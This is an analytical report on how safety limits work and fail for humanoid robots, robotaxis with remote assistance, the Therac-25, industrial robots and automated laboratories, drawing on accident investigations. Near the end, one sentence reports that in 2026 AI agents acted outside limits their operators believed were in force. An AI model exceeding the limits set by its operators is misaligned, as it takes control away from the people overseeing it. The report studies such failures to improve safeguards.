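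Humanoid makers told the reporter that they knew of no one who had been seriously injured or killed by one of these robots. This is weak evidence of safety because few humanoids work close to people, and their numbers are rising fast. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 over the whole year. If 100,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year and had one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for level *d*, there would be 200 such failures a year.

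No published ISO standard yet covers balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for one, posted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover legged and wheeled robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It would apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and a separate Part 2 would cover installation.

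ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to a talk by Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, reported in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO lists the text as a committee draft on which consultation has begun. It must still become a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and then pass a final vote on the same terms. Franklin expects publication in about May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard.

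Until then, integrators can keep people out of reach of a falling robot. Agility, whose humanoids already work at an auto-parts factory, runs them inside a Plexiglas cage.

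## Driverless vehicles and remote human help

A factory can cage a robot to keep people away from it, but a driverless taxi works on streets full of people. It also meets unplanned conditions, such as a flooded street or a lane that road workers closed an hour ago. A human driver would usually notice these and slow down, turn round or stop. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen have argued that a vehicle without a driver must enforce its own limits as a safety requirement. A written operational design domain, which sets out the conditions the vehicle is designed for, protects people only if the vehicle can detect when it is leaving those conditions.

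### How a vehicle detects its limits

Rain, sensor faults and closed roads are harder to detect than a vehicle's position or the time of day, and each requires a different response.

Rain shortens the distance at which sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. The vehicle must be able to stop within that distance, so

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *d* is the detection distance, *v* the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the rate at which the vehicle can brake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. At 65 mph it needs about 120 metres. If heavy rain cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, its highest safe speed is 20 metres per second, or 45 mph. On a city street the car might not have to slow down at all. On a freeway where other traffic is doing 65 mph, leaving at the next exit may be safer than continuing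 at 45.

A car can detect some sensor faults, for example when a camera stops sending images or disagrees with a laser scanner that covers the same area. A remote assistant cannot repair a camera, so the car has to reach the minimal risk condition with the equipment that still works.

Remote help is most useful at a closed road, where the car may identify the cones but find no permitted route around them. However, the car must identify the closure before it can request help.

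### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have repeatedly mishandled lane closures and construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A passenger who rode through a construction zone that month told CBS News that the car sped up despite signs and flashing lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet.

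According to the recall filing, the software may have either given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Remote assistance probably would not have helped in either case. Nothing would trigger a request for help if the software classified a closed lane as open, and there would be no time to wait for an answer while the car was avoiding another hazard at speed.

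Waymo's driverless cars returned to freeways in July after a software update. On 5 November, three of them drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It said the encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

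The ban replaces a limit the cars could not reliably detect, the edge of a construction zone, with one they can check on a map. In May, Waymo had similarly paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Such broad limits are easier to enforce, but they rule out many trips the cars could have made safely.

### From request to answer

When a car does detect that it needs help, companies handle the request slightly differently. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car can pass it only by crossing a line it normally may not cross. A car run by Motional, another robotaxi developer, would typically stop and send its remote staff a description of the scene with a proposed plan. A Waymo car may send a request while it is still driving, even if it can proceed confidently without an answer. Waymo says in its letter to Senator Markey that its cars resolve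 the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies.

Waymo's software assigns each request from a car to an available assistant with the right certification. Simple requests include checking whether a car is clean, and more complex ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant looks at the scene, answers, and then waits for a request from another car. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

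The onboard system then compares the advice with current conditions. Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter its path. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The assistant then suggested merging back into the lane, and the car did so.

If remote staff cannot resolve the problem, a Motional car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it. If the connection fails, a Waymo car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

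Tesla also allows remote driving, but only if advice and single commands, such as moving the car a short distance, changing its destination or restarting a system, have failed. A remote operator can then take direct control when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and the software caps the speed at 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary. The company aims to move a badly placed car without waiting for a person to reach it.

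The 10 mph cap matches the speed above which Cummings and others considered a remote takeover unsafe. It also limits how far a car travels during a network delay. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost 9 metres at 65 mph.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool for cars that stop in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

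### What Senator Markey asked

Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on the findings, states that none of the seven companies disclosed how often people help their vehicles. The office considers this information essential for judging how autonomous the vehicles are.

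Waymo replied that its assistants do not passively monitor cars, and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive because the cars resolve most requests without an answer. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but the senator had also asked what share of remote sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo called this information a trade secret, and gave the same reason for not describing any crashes or near misses to which remote assistance had contributed.

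Motional reported no such crashes or near misses, and was slightly more open about what its staff do. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests the cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but because these figures are shares of sessions, they do not show how often the cars need help overall.

The companies disclosed more about the network delay between vehicle and assistant.

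| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case reported |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The senator's office warns that such delays could leave an assistant with outdated information, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Assistants take seconds to answer, which is too slow for a car that needs help within a few tenths of a second, whether they work in Michigan or the Philippines. The extra 100 milliseconds it takes to reach Waymo's staff in the Philippines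 adds little to that wait.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The senator's office also objects that these assistants need only a local driving licence. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars operate. Error rates for different groups of assistants would show whether the licence matters, but neither the companies nor the senator's office published them.

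### How much help 70 people can give

Waymo's other figures can be used to estimate how often its cars could get help from an assistant. In February 2026 it had about 43 vehicles for each of the roughly 70 assistants on duty. Under the fan-out formula, a car must therefore be able to run alone for at least 42 times as long as an assistant spends helping it. If each request took 20 seconds of an assistant's time (an invented figure) and the assistants were never idle, every car could request help about once every 14 minutes. If only half the fleet were on the road, each of those cars could request help about every 7 minutes.

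The number of trips gives a tighter limit. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars made about 400,000 paid trips a week. That leaves

11,760 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds per trip

At about 10 miles of driving for each paid trip, this is about 11 seconds of human attention per mile. The real figure must be lower, because assistants are sometimes idle and some of their work, such as checking whether a car is clean, is unrelated to driving.

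These numbers rule out the suspicion that remote staff are secretly driving Waymo's cars, but they do not measure how often the cars depend on human judgement. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the same staff could be answering five requests on every trip, or one request every hundred trips and spending most of the day waiting.

### Passing stopped school buses

How often assistants answer matters less if the cars can detect and reject a wrong answer. A series of incidents with school buses has tested this ability. In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop when a school bus on an undivided road displays its red lights to pick up or drop off children. Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

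Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

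The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December, reporting 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

According to Government Technology, Austin's school district counted 19 violations, and its lawyer wrote that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that the software was in place. The update took until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, but that cannot explain the violations in January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by the end of that month.

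The district asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Such a limit would have been easy to enforce, since it depends only on place and time, but it would have taken the cars off the road at busy hours. Waymo argued that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters safely each week, and better than human drivers.

One of the January violations involved a remote assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident, which happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question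 "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. The assistant may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, but the NTSB has not yet determined why the answer was wrong.

The senator's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked in the United States, and the office's report describes foreign licences as an issue with Waymo's overseas staff. The bus was standing still with its signals on throughout, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown the same thing.

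Another violation followed on 25 March, and the NTSB is investigating that one too, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police do not issue a citation for every violation.

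### Advice a vehicle cannot check

Every company told Senator Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its system can reject any guidance it assesses as unsafe. Whether a vehicle can reject dangerous advice depends on the kind of advice.

A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors. If an assistant proposes a route through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. The assistant in Michigan instead answered a factual question from the car. The car could not confidently establish the answer itself, so it had little evidence with which to reject what the assistant said.

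For the same reason, the recall correction may not have helped. It made the software prioritize staying stopped for a bus with active signals over keeping out of the way. If the assistant's answer led the software to treat the signals as inactive, that rule no longer applied, and the car would still have passed the bus even with the correction working as intended.

The car was already in a safe place when it requested remote help, and the response allowed it to proceed. Remote assistance can therefore contribute to harm even if the car never needs help to stop, contrary to the companies' description of it as a harmless extra.

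An invented example shows how much risk can remain after a single answer. Suppose a car stops 1,000 times when it is 70% sure that a bus has active signals, and its estimates are accurate, so the signals are active 700 times. If assistants are wrong 2% of the time, they wrongly answer "No" in 14 of those cases and correctly answer "No" in 294 of the other 300. The signals are therefore active in 14 of the 308 cases where the car receives a "No", or 4.5%, which is far too often for it to drive past children on that answer alone.

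Asking two assistants would reduce the share to about 0.1% only if their mistakes were independent. If both saw the same glare in the same camera image, they might well make the same mistake. A company could instead prevent assistants' answers from overriding the car's detection of a stop arm, unless the car's software reached high confidence that the detection was wrong. Some cars would then wait behind parked buses for longer than necessary, which seems a minor drawback.

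Wrong advice from a remote helper does not turn off a car's collision avoidance. According to Waymo's recall filing, the sensors kept working as the cars passed the school buses, and none of the incidents it covers led to a collision. But a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop, which is why drivers have to stop for school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her.

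### Many vehicles asking at once

A remote helper's correct answer can also come too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped before intersections with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

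Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, so they could cross without help. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, the company described a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which caused a backlog and delayed some answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

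The fan-out formula does not account for such a surge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and need a 20-second check from a person. Each car then needs a person for 20 of every 140 seconds, so the fleet needs about 114 people. If only 70 are available, they complete 3.5 checks a second and take about 229 seconds to help every car once. Each car spends about 89 of those seconds waiting, and about 310 cars are in the queue at any moment.

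If the cars requested help at only half the signals, they would need about 62 people to respond, and most of the waiting would disappear. A modest change in how often cars request help can therefore determine whether the service works or blocks traffic across the city.

Waymo chose this kind of solution and announced an update that alerts cars to power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It had set up the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and said it was adapting them to its current size. The update removes some human checks in an unusual situation, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle these intersections alone. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they handle them well, although Waymo has not said how many took place after a person answered a car's request for confirmation.

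During the power cut, Waymo suspended service. Smart Cities Dive (2025) quotes the company as saying that it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Zoox describes a way to act earlier, which is to track how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. This works best if the company sees the surge coming, because turning away new passengers does not help the cars already waiting at intersections.

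Several companies, including Aurora, Motional and Waymo, treat pulling over or stopping as the safe response when remote help or the connection fails. This is usually safe for one vehicle on a quiet street, but many vehicles stopping at once can block buses, ambulances and each other. CBS News reported that Waymo's cars disrupted San Francisco's traffic again during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, but did not say whether a shortage of remote help contributed.

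### Rules for remote staff

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. On 31 March 2026, he asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations (Markey, 2026). His letter was more measured than his report's title, describing remote assistants as "not inherently unsafe" and possibly an important backup.

California has gone further. Zoox's letter cites state requirements for training remote staff. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving, and let police cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law.

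Elsewhere, companies rely largely on voluntary standards. An industry group published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against that practice. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre, examined the training and confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice. Such an audit can show that assistants are well trained and do not drive the cars. Regulators would also need to know how often assistants give wrong answers, how often the cars act on them, and how many cars can ask for help at once before the answers come too late.

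## How automated limits fail

Accident investigators can obtain logs, video and sworn testimony that companies rarely publish. Their records show that protection can fail even when no software approves a command that exceeds its limit. A manufacturer may have left out an interlock, or a robot may be unable to detect a person. A manoeuvre meant to make a vehicle safe can injure someone, and workers may bypass a safeguard that slows them down.

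### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter then weakened and evened out the X-rays. This beam was about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive dose.

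The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam to protect patients from overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware on its successor, the Therac-25, and relied more on software. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, which gave six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

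One of these occurred at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could leave the data-entry stage before it had registered every correction. Only someone who edited quickly would trigger the fault, and this operator had become fast with experience. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggest that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

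The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the dose monitor. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. Such pauses were common, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

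The patient was getting up from the table when the operator pressed the key, and he felt a second shock. She was outside the shielded room, with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator treated another patient at Tyler and triggered the same fault. This time the intercom worked, and she went in as soon as she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. He died within three weeks. An operator with a working monitor might have spared the first patient a second exposure, but nobody could have interrupted a dose that took less than a second.

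A hardware interlock could have prevented both deaths. The older Therac-20 had the same programming error. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and he traced this to the unusual ways they edited the settings. The machine's separate circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. The two models differed in other ways, but it is rare to find accident records that allow such a close comparison of the same error with and without an interlock.

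AECL had received earlier warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to add an independent interlock on the turntable and to make the machine end a treatment after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL did not fit the interlock then, and only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected overdose, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Because the manufacturer had not told them about the other cases, even hospital staff who watched their patients closely could not recognise the pattern.

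In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose at Yakima. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, then asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. Leveson and Turner describe the main protections added afterward, including an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. The FDA said it could not be certain that all the software errors had been found, but was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe.

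Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may fail together with the software it is meant to guard against.

### A robot that moved boxes of peppers

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to inspect this one's sensor. The robot, which lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, pushed him against a conveyor belt with its arm and crushed his face and chest. The Korea Times (2023), relaying a news agency report that cited the police, wrote that the robot appeared to have identified him as a box.

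The robot may have had no means of distinguishing people from boxes, although this account suggests that it could recognise people and made a mistake. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reports that the head of investigations at the local police station said the machine was not an advanced robot powered by artificial intelligence and "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". Such a machine may respond to anything that triggers its sensor.

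The difference matters for prevention. A manufacturer that believes the robot misidentified him might add a camera and train software to recognise people. A simpler remedy is to keep the arm from moving at working speed whenever someone is within reach.

According to Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine, but they were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed. Human error and poor design can both contribute to the same death. An inspector may mistakenly stand within reach of a live robot, but a good installation allows for that mistake because inspectors have to approach robots as part of their job.

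A colleague watching from a stop button might not have saved him. If, to use invented numbers, the arm moved at 1 metre per second and the colleague took half a second to react, the arm would have travelled 50 centimetres before it began to brake. A personal padlock on the main switch would have prevented the accident if the inspection did not require power. If he had to test the sensor with the power on, ISO 10218's speed limit of 250 millimetres per second would have cut that distance to about 12 centimetres, and he could have stopped the arm himself by releasing a hand-held enabling switch.

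Two other accidents in South Korea suggest that the problem is wider than one plant. SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death* reports that in March 2023 a robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car parts factory in Gunsan, and that in 2022 another robot killed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek. Three cases are too few to show how often such accidents happen, but at least two of the victims were examining the robot, which brings people closer to it than normal production does.

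### A car that pulled over after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the car detected a collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one on the technical causes.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human driver in the lane next to the Cruise car hit her and fled. She landed in front of the Cruise car.

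| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The other driver's car hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds after | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car |
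| 8.8 seconds after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to reach its minimal risk condition by pulling over, which might have been sensible after a minor collision. The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify them. The car dragged her 20 feet before stopping because it detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it could have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

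Remote monitoring would not have prevented the dragging, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again and was already pulling over when the remote staff connected. A driver in the car probably would have prevented it. Even according to the technical report that Cruise commissioned, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

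Koopman argues that a safety driver might also have prevented the first impact. This is less certain, because the driver would have had to anticipate that the other car would throw the pedestrian into the lane. But there were warning signs. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software also did not detect that she and the other car were on paths that could collide. When she entered the Cruise car's lane for the second time, it could still have avoided her by braking immediately. However, a safety driver does not always prevent a collision, as one was at the wheel when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

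A simple interlock could have prevented the dragging by keeping the car stopped after the collision until a person had established where everyone was. The car would have needed to detect that it had hit something, which it did, but not to classify the crash correctly. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance, and the delay might have been brief in this case because the remote staff connected within five seconds.

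He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that clear the road quickly. Stopped cars do cause harm, as they did during the 2025 power cut in San Francisco. A remote assistant can also wrongly tell a car to go, as one did beside the school bus in Austin. But collisions are much rarer than requests for help at a junction, so a company could require cars to wait after each collision, and even require a second opinion, without blocking many streets.

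People also failed to act on what they had seen. Remote contractors in Arizona could see and hear the collision and the car pulling over, but Cruise first classified the crash as minor. Its crisis team did not have a clear account of the dragging until more than six hours later. A bystander called the emergency services within about two minutes, but Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did. Remote assistants therefore need a procedure for reporting what the cameras show, as well as a connection to the car.

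The next day, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). Cruise later said it had played, or tried to play, the full video in its meetings, and that the law firm's evidence did not establish that it intended to mislead. The firm found that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging was arguably the main reason for the shutdown, more than the crash itself. He also warns that both reports may present the company in the most favourable light, which makes their admissions more credible than their excuses.

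### A gate that nobody locked

Protection can also fail because people stop using it. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, worked at a car parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, run by Ajin USA. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the factory's robot cells. When she went in to clear the fault, a robot started up and its arm crushed her against another machine, and she died the next day.

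Ajin had a suitable procedure for entering a robot cell. Workers had to switch the robots to manual and open a gate at the back, which deactivated the robots. Each person then had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that nobody could close it. In *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a judge at OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, described security video from that day showing employees and supervisors entering through the front of the cells without hanging a lock. Light curtains protected people who reached in from the front, but not someone at the sensor Elsea was trying to clear.

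In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times in front of supervisors, who did not stop them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Two supervisors then entered the cell. Elsea was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor when the robot hit her. The supervisor later testified that he had assumed the machine was locked out. He also claimed that he had never seen anyone skip the procedure, but the judge found that this claim was fabricated. He conceded that a single lock on the open gate would have kept the robot from moving.

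Operators had a small but constant incentive to skip the lockout. One testified that replacing a robot's worn welding tip took three to four minutes with the lockout and one to two without it. Another said she changed tips four or five times a day. These accounts suggest that skipping the lockout saved each operator roughly 8 to 10 minutes a day. The saving mattered because the factory was under pressure. Bloomberg's *Inside Alabama's auto jobs boom* (2017) reports that Elsea's team rarely reached its high production quota, that the robots often broke down, and that maintenance staff were slow to arrive.

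Workers also come to believe from experience that skipping a lock is safe, because usually nothing happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot starts up and seriously injures someone in one of every 100,000 unlocked entries. A worker who enters five times a day, 250 days a year, makes 1,250 entries a year and would work for 80 years on average before being hurt. But 40 such workers make 50,000 entries a year, so their employer should expect a serious injury about every two years. Each worker saves time every day, but the danger is apparent only across the whole workforce. Users of coding agents face a similar trade-off, with less risk of death, when they turn off permission checks.

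A company can see dangers that its workers do not, and Ajin's managers had received warnings. These included an email in October 2014 that some managers condoned skipping the lockout, and another, six weeks before Elsea's death, that nobody was strictly enforcing the rule. But a supervisor who enforces it loses production that day and gets no visible benefit, because prevented accidents leave no record. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) quotes an official as saying that Elsea died because her employer "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production".

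A better limit would depend less on each worker remembering to use a lock. A laser scanner covering the floor inside the cell, combined with a restart interlock, could keep the robots stopped until everyone had left. Ajin could also have reduced the need to enter the cell, where workers had to wipe welding dust off the sensors by hand. A dust cover, or sensors that workers could reach from outside, might have removed both the danger and the reason for taking a shortcut.

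The case also shows why rates of bypassing are hard to measure. An OSHA inspector visiting the plant in March 2016 saw nobody break the lockout rules. Workers testified that word of his visit had spread and that everyone was told to be on their best behaviour. Three months later, a camera that nobody seemed to notice recorded repeated entries without lockout. Surveys could also undercount bypassing if workers fear punishment for answering honestly. In addition, a single factory cannot provide a rate for a whole industry.

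Machine records would be harder to manipulate to make safety look better than it is. If a worker clears a fault that can't be reached from outside the cell, but the switch on the back gate has not opened, somebody has probably gone in without protection. A company could count such cases every week without waiting for an inspection or an injury.

Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to a wilful safety violation. The court fined it $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. The court also imposed three years of probation with weekly lockout inspections, an outside auditor and a way for workers to report dangers anonymously. The auditor may be the most useful of these measures, because an auditor has no production quota to meet. In 2023 a judge upheld most of OSHA's citations, with penalties of more than $1.3 million, but the commission directed the decision for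 review (OSHRC, *ALJ Decision in Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*).

### Failures in automated laboratories

Automated laboratories carry similar risks. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a preprint that compares them with driverless cars and other autonomous systems, calls for safeguards against accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. The failures that developers and researchers have described are milder. They include Genentech's foaming sample and the automated synthesis that continued with the wrong compound. Exin's code change during surgery on a mouse came closer to a serious accident.

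These accounts come from journalists or the people who ran the experiments, and no accident investigator has tested them the way a court tested Ajin's account. They also don't include the number of uneventful runs, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. To calculate one, a laboratory would have to record every near miss and the hours its machines ran.

A human observer may be more useful in a laboratory than beside the Therac-25, because many experiments go wrong slowly. Genentech's staff, for example, recognised the foam and corrected the agent. But the synthesis and Exin cases needed better protection rather than more observation, because a person watching the synthesis would have seen the same misleading reading as the software, and the people present at Exin chose to have the code changed.

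Limits also have to withstand deliberate attempts to get past them. Attackers have targeted industrial safety controllers, and in 2026 AI agents acted outside limits that their operators thought were in force. The Maryland researchers wrote scripts to find weaknesses in their own filter and discovered several before any experiment depended on the filter. A laboratory can test its own limits the same way before it leaves an agent running overnight, and can fit a physical cut-off that software cannot override.

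## Output and safety when supervision is reduced

Accident investigations leave out the runs and trips that ended well. To judge whether removing supervisors is worthwhile, a company needs to compare how much its machines produce and how often they cause harm when doing the same work with and without supervision. Laboratories have published figures on output, and Waymo has published detailed figures on crashes. For factories, the main sources record injuries but not the hours people spent near robots.

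### What automated laboratories produced

AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan DNA experiments, write the code that runs the instruments and analyse the results. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that the system ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster and that people only restocked reagents and serviced the hardware.

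In an earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed the platform on several similar procedures. When the software merged them so that one movement of a multi-tip pipette served several tubes, the time fell from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, a 3.6-fold gain. For three unrelated experiments, it fell from 472.7 minutes to 303.9, about a 1.6-fold gain. In both cases the baseline was the same platform running the jobs one after another. If the *Nature* figure uses the same baseline, as seems likely, it reflects better scheduling, not the effect of removing people.

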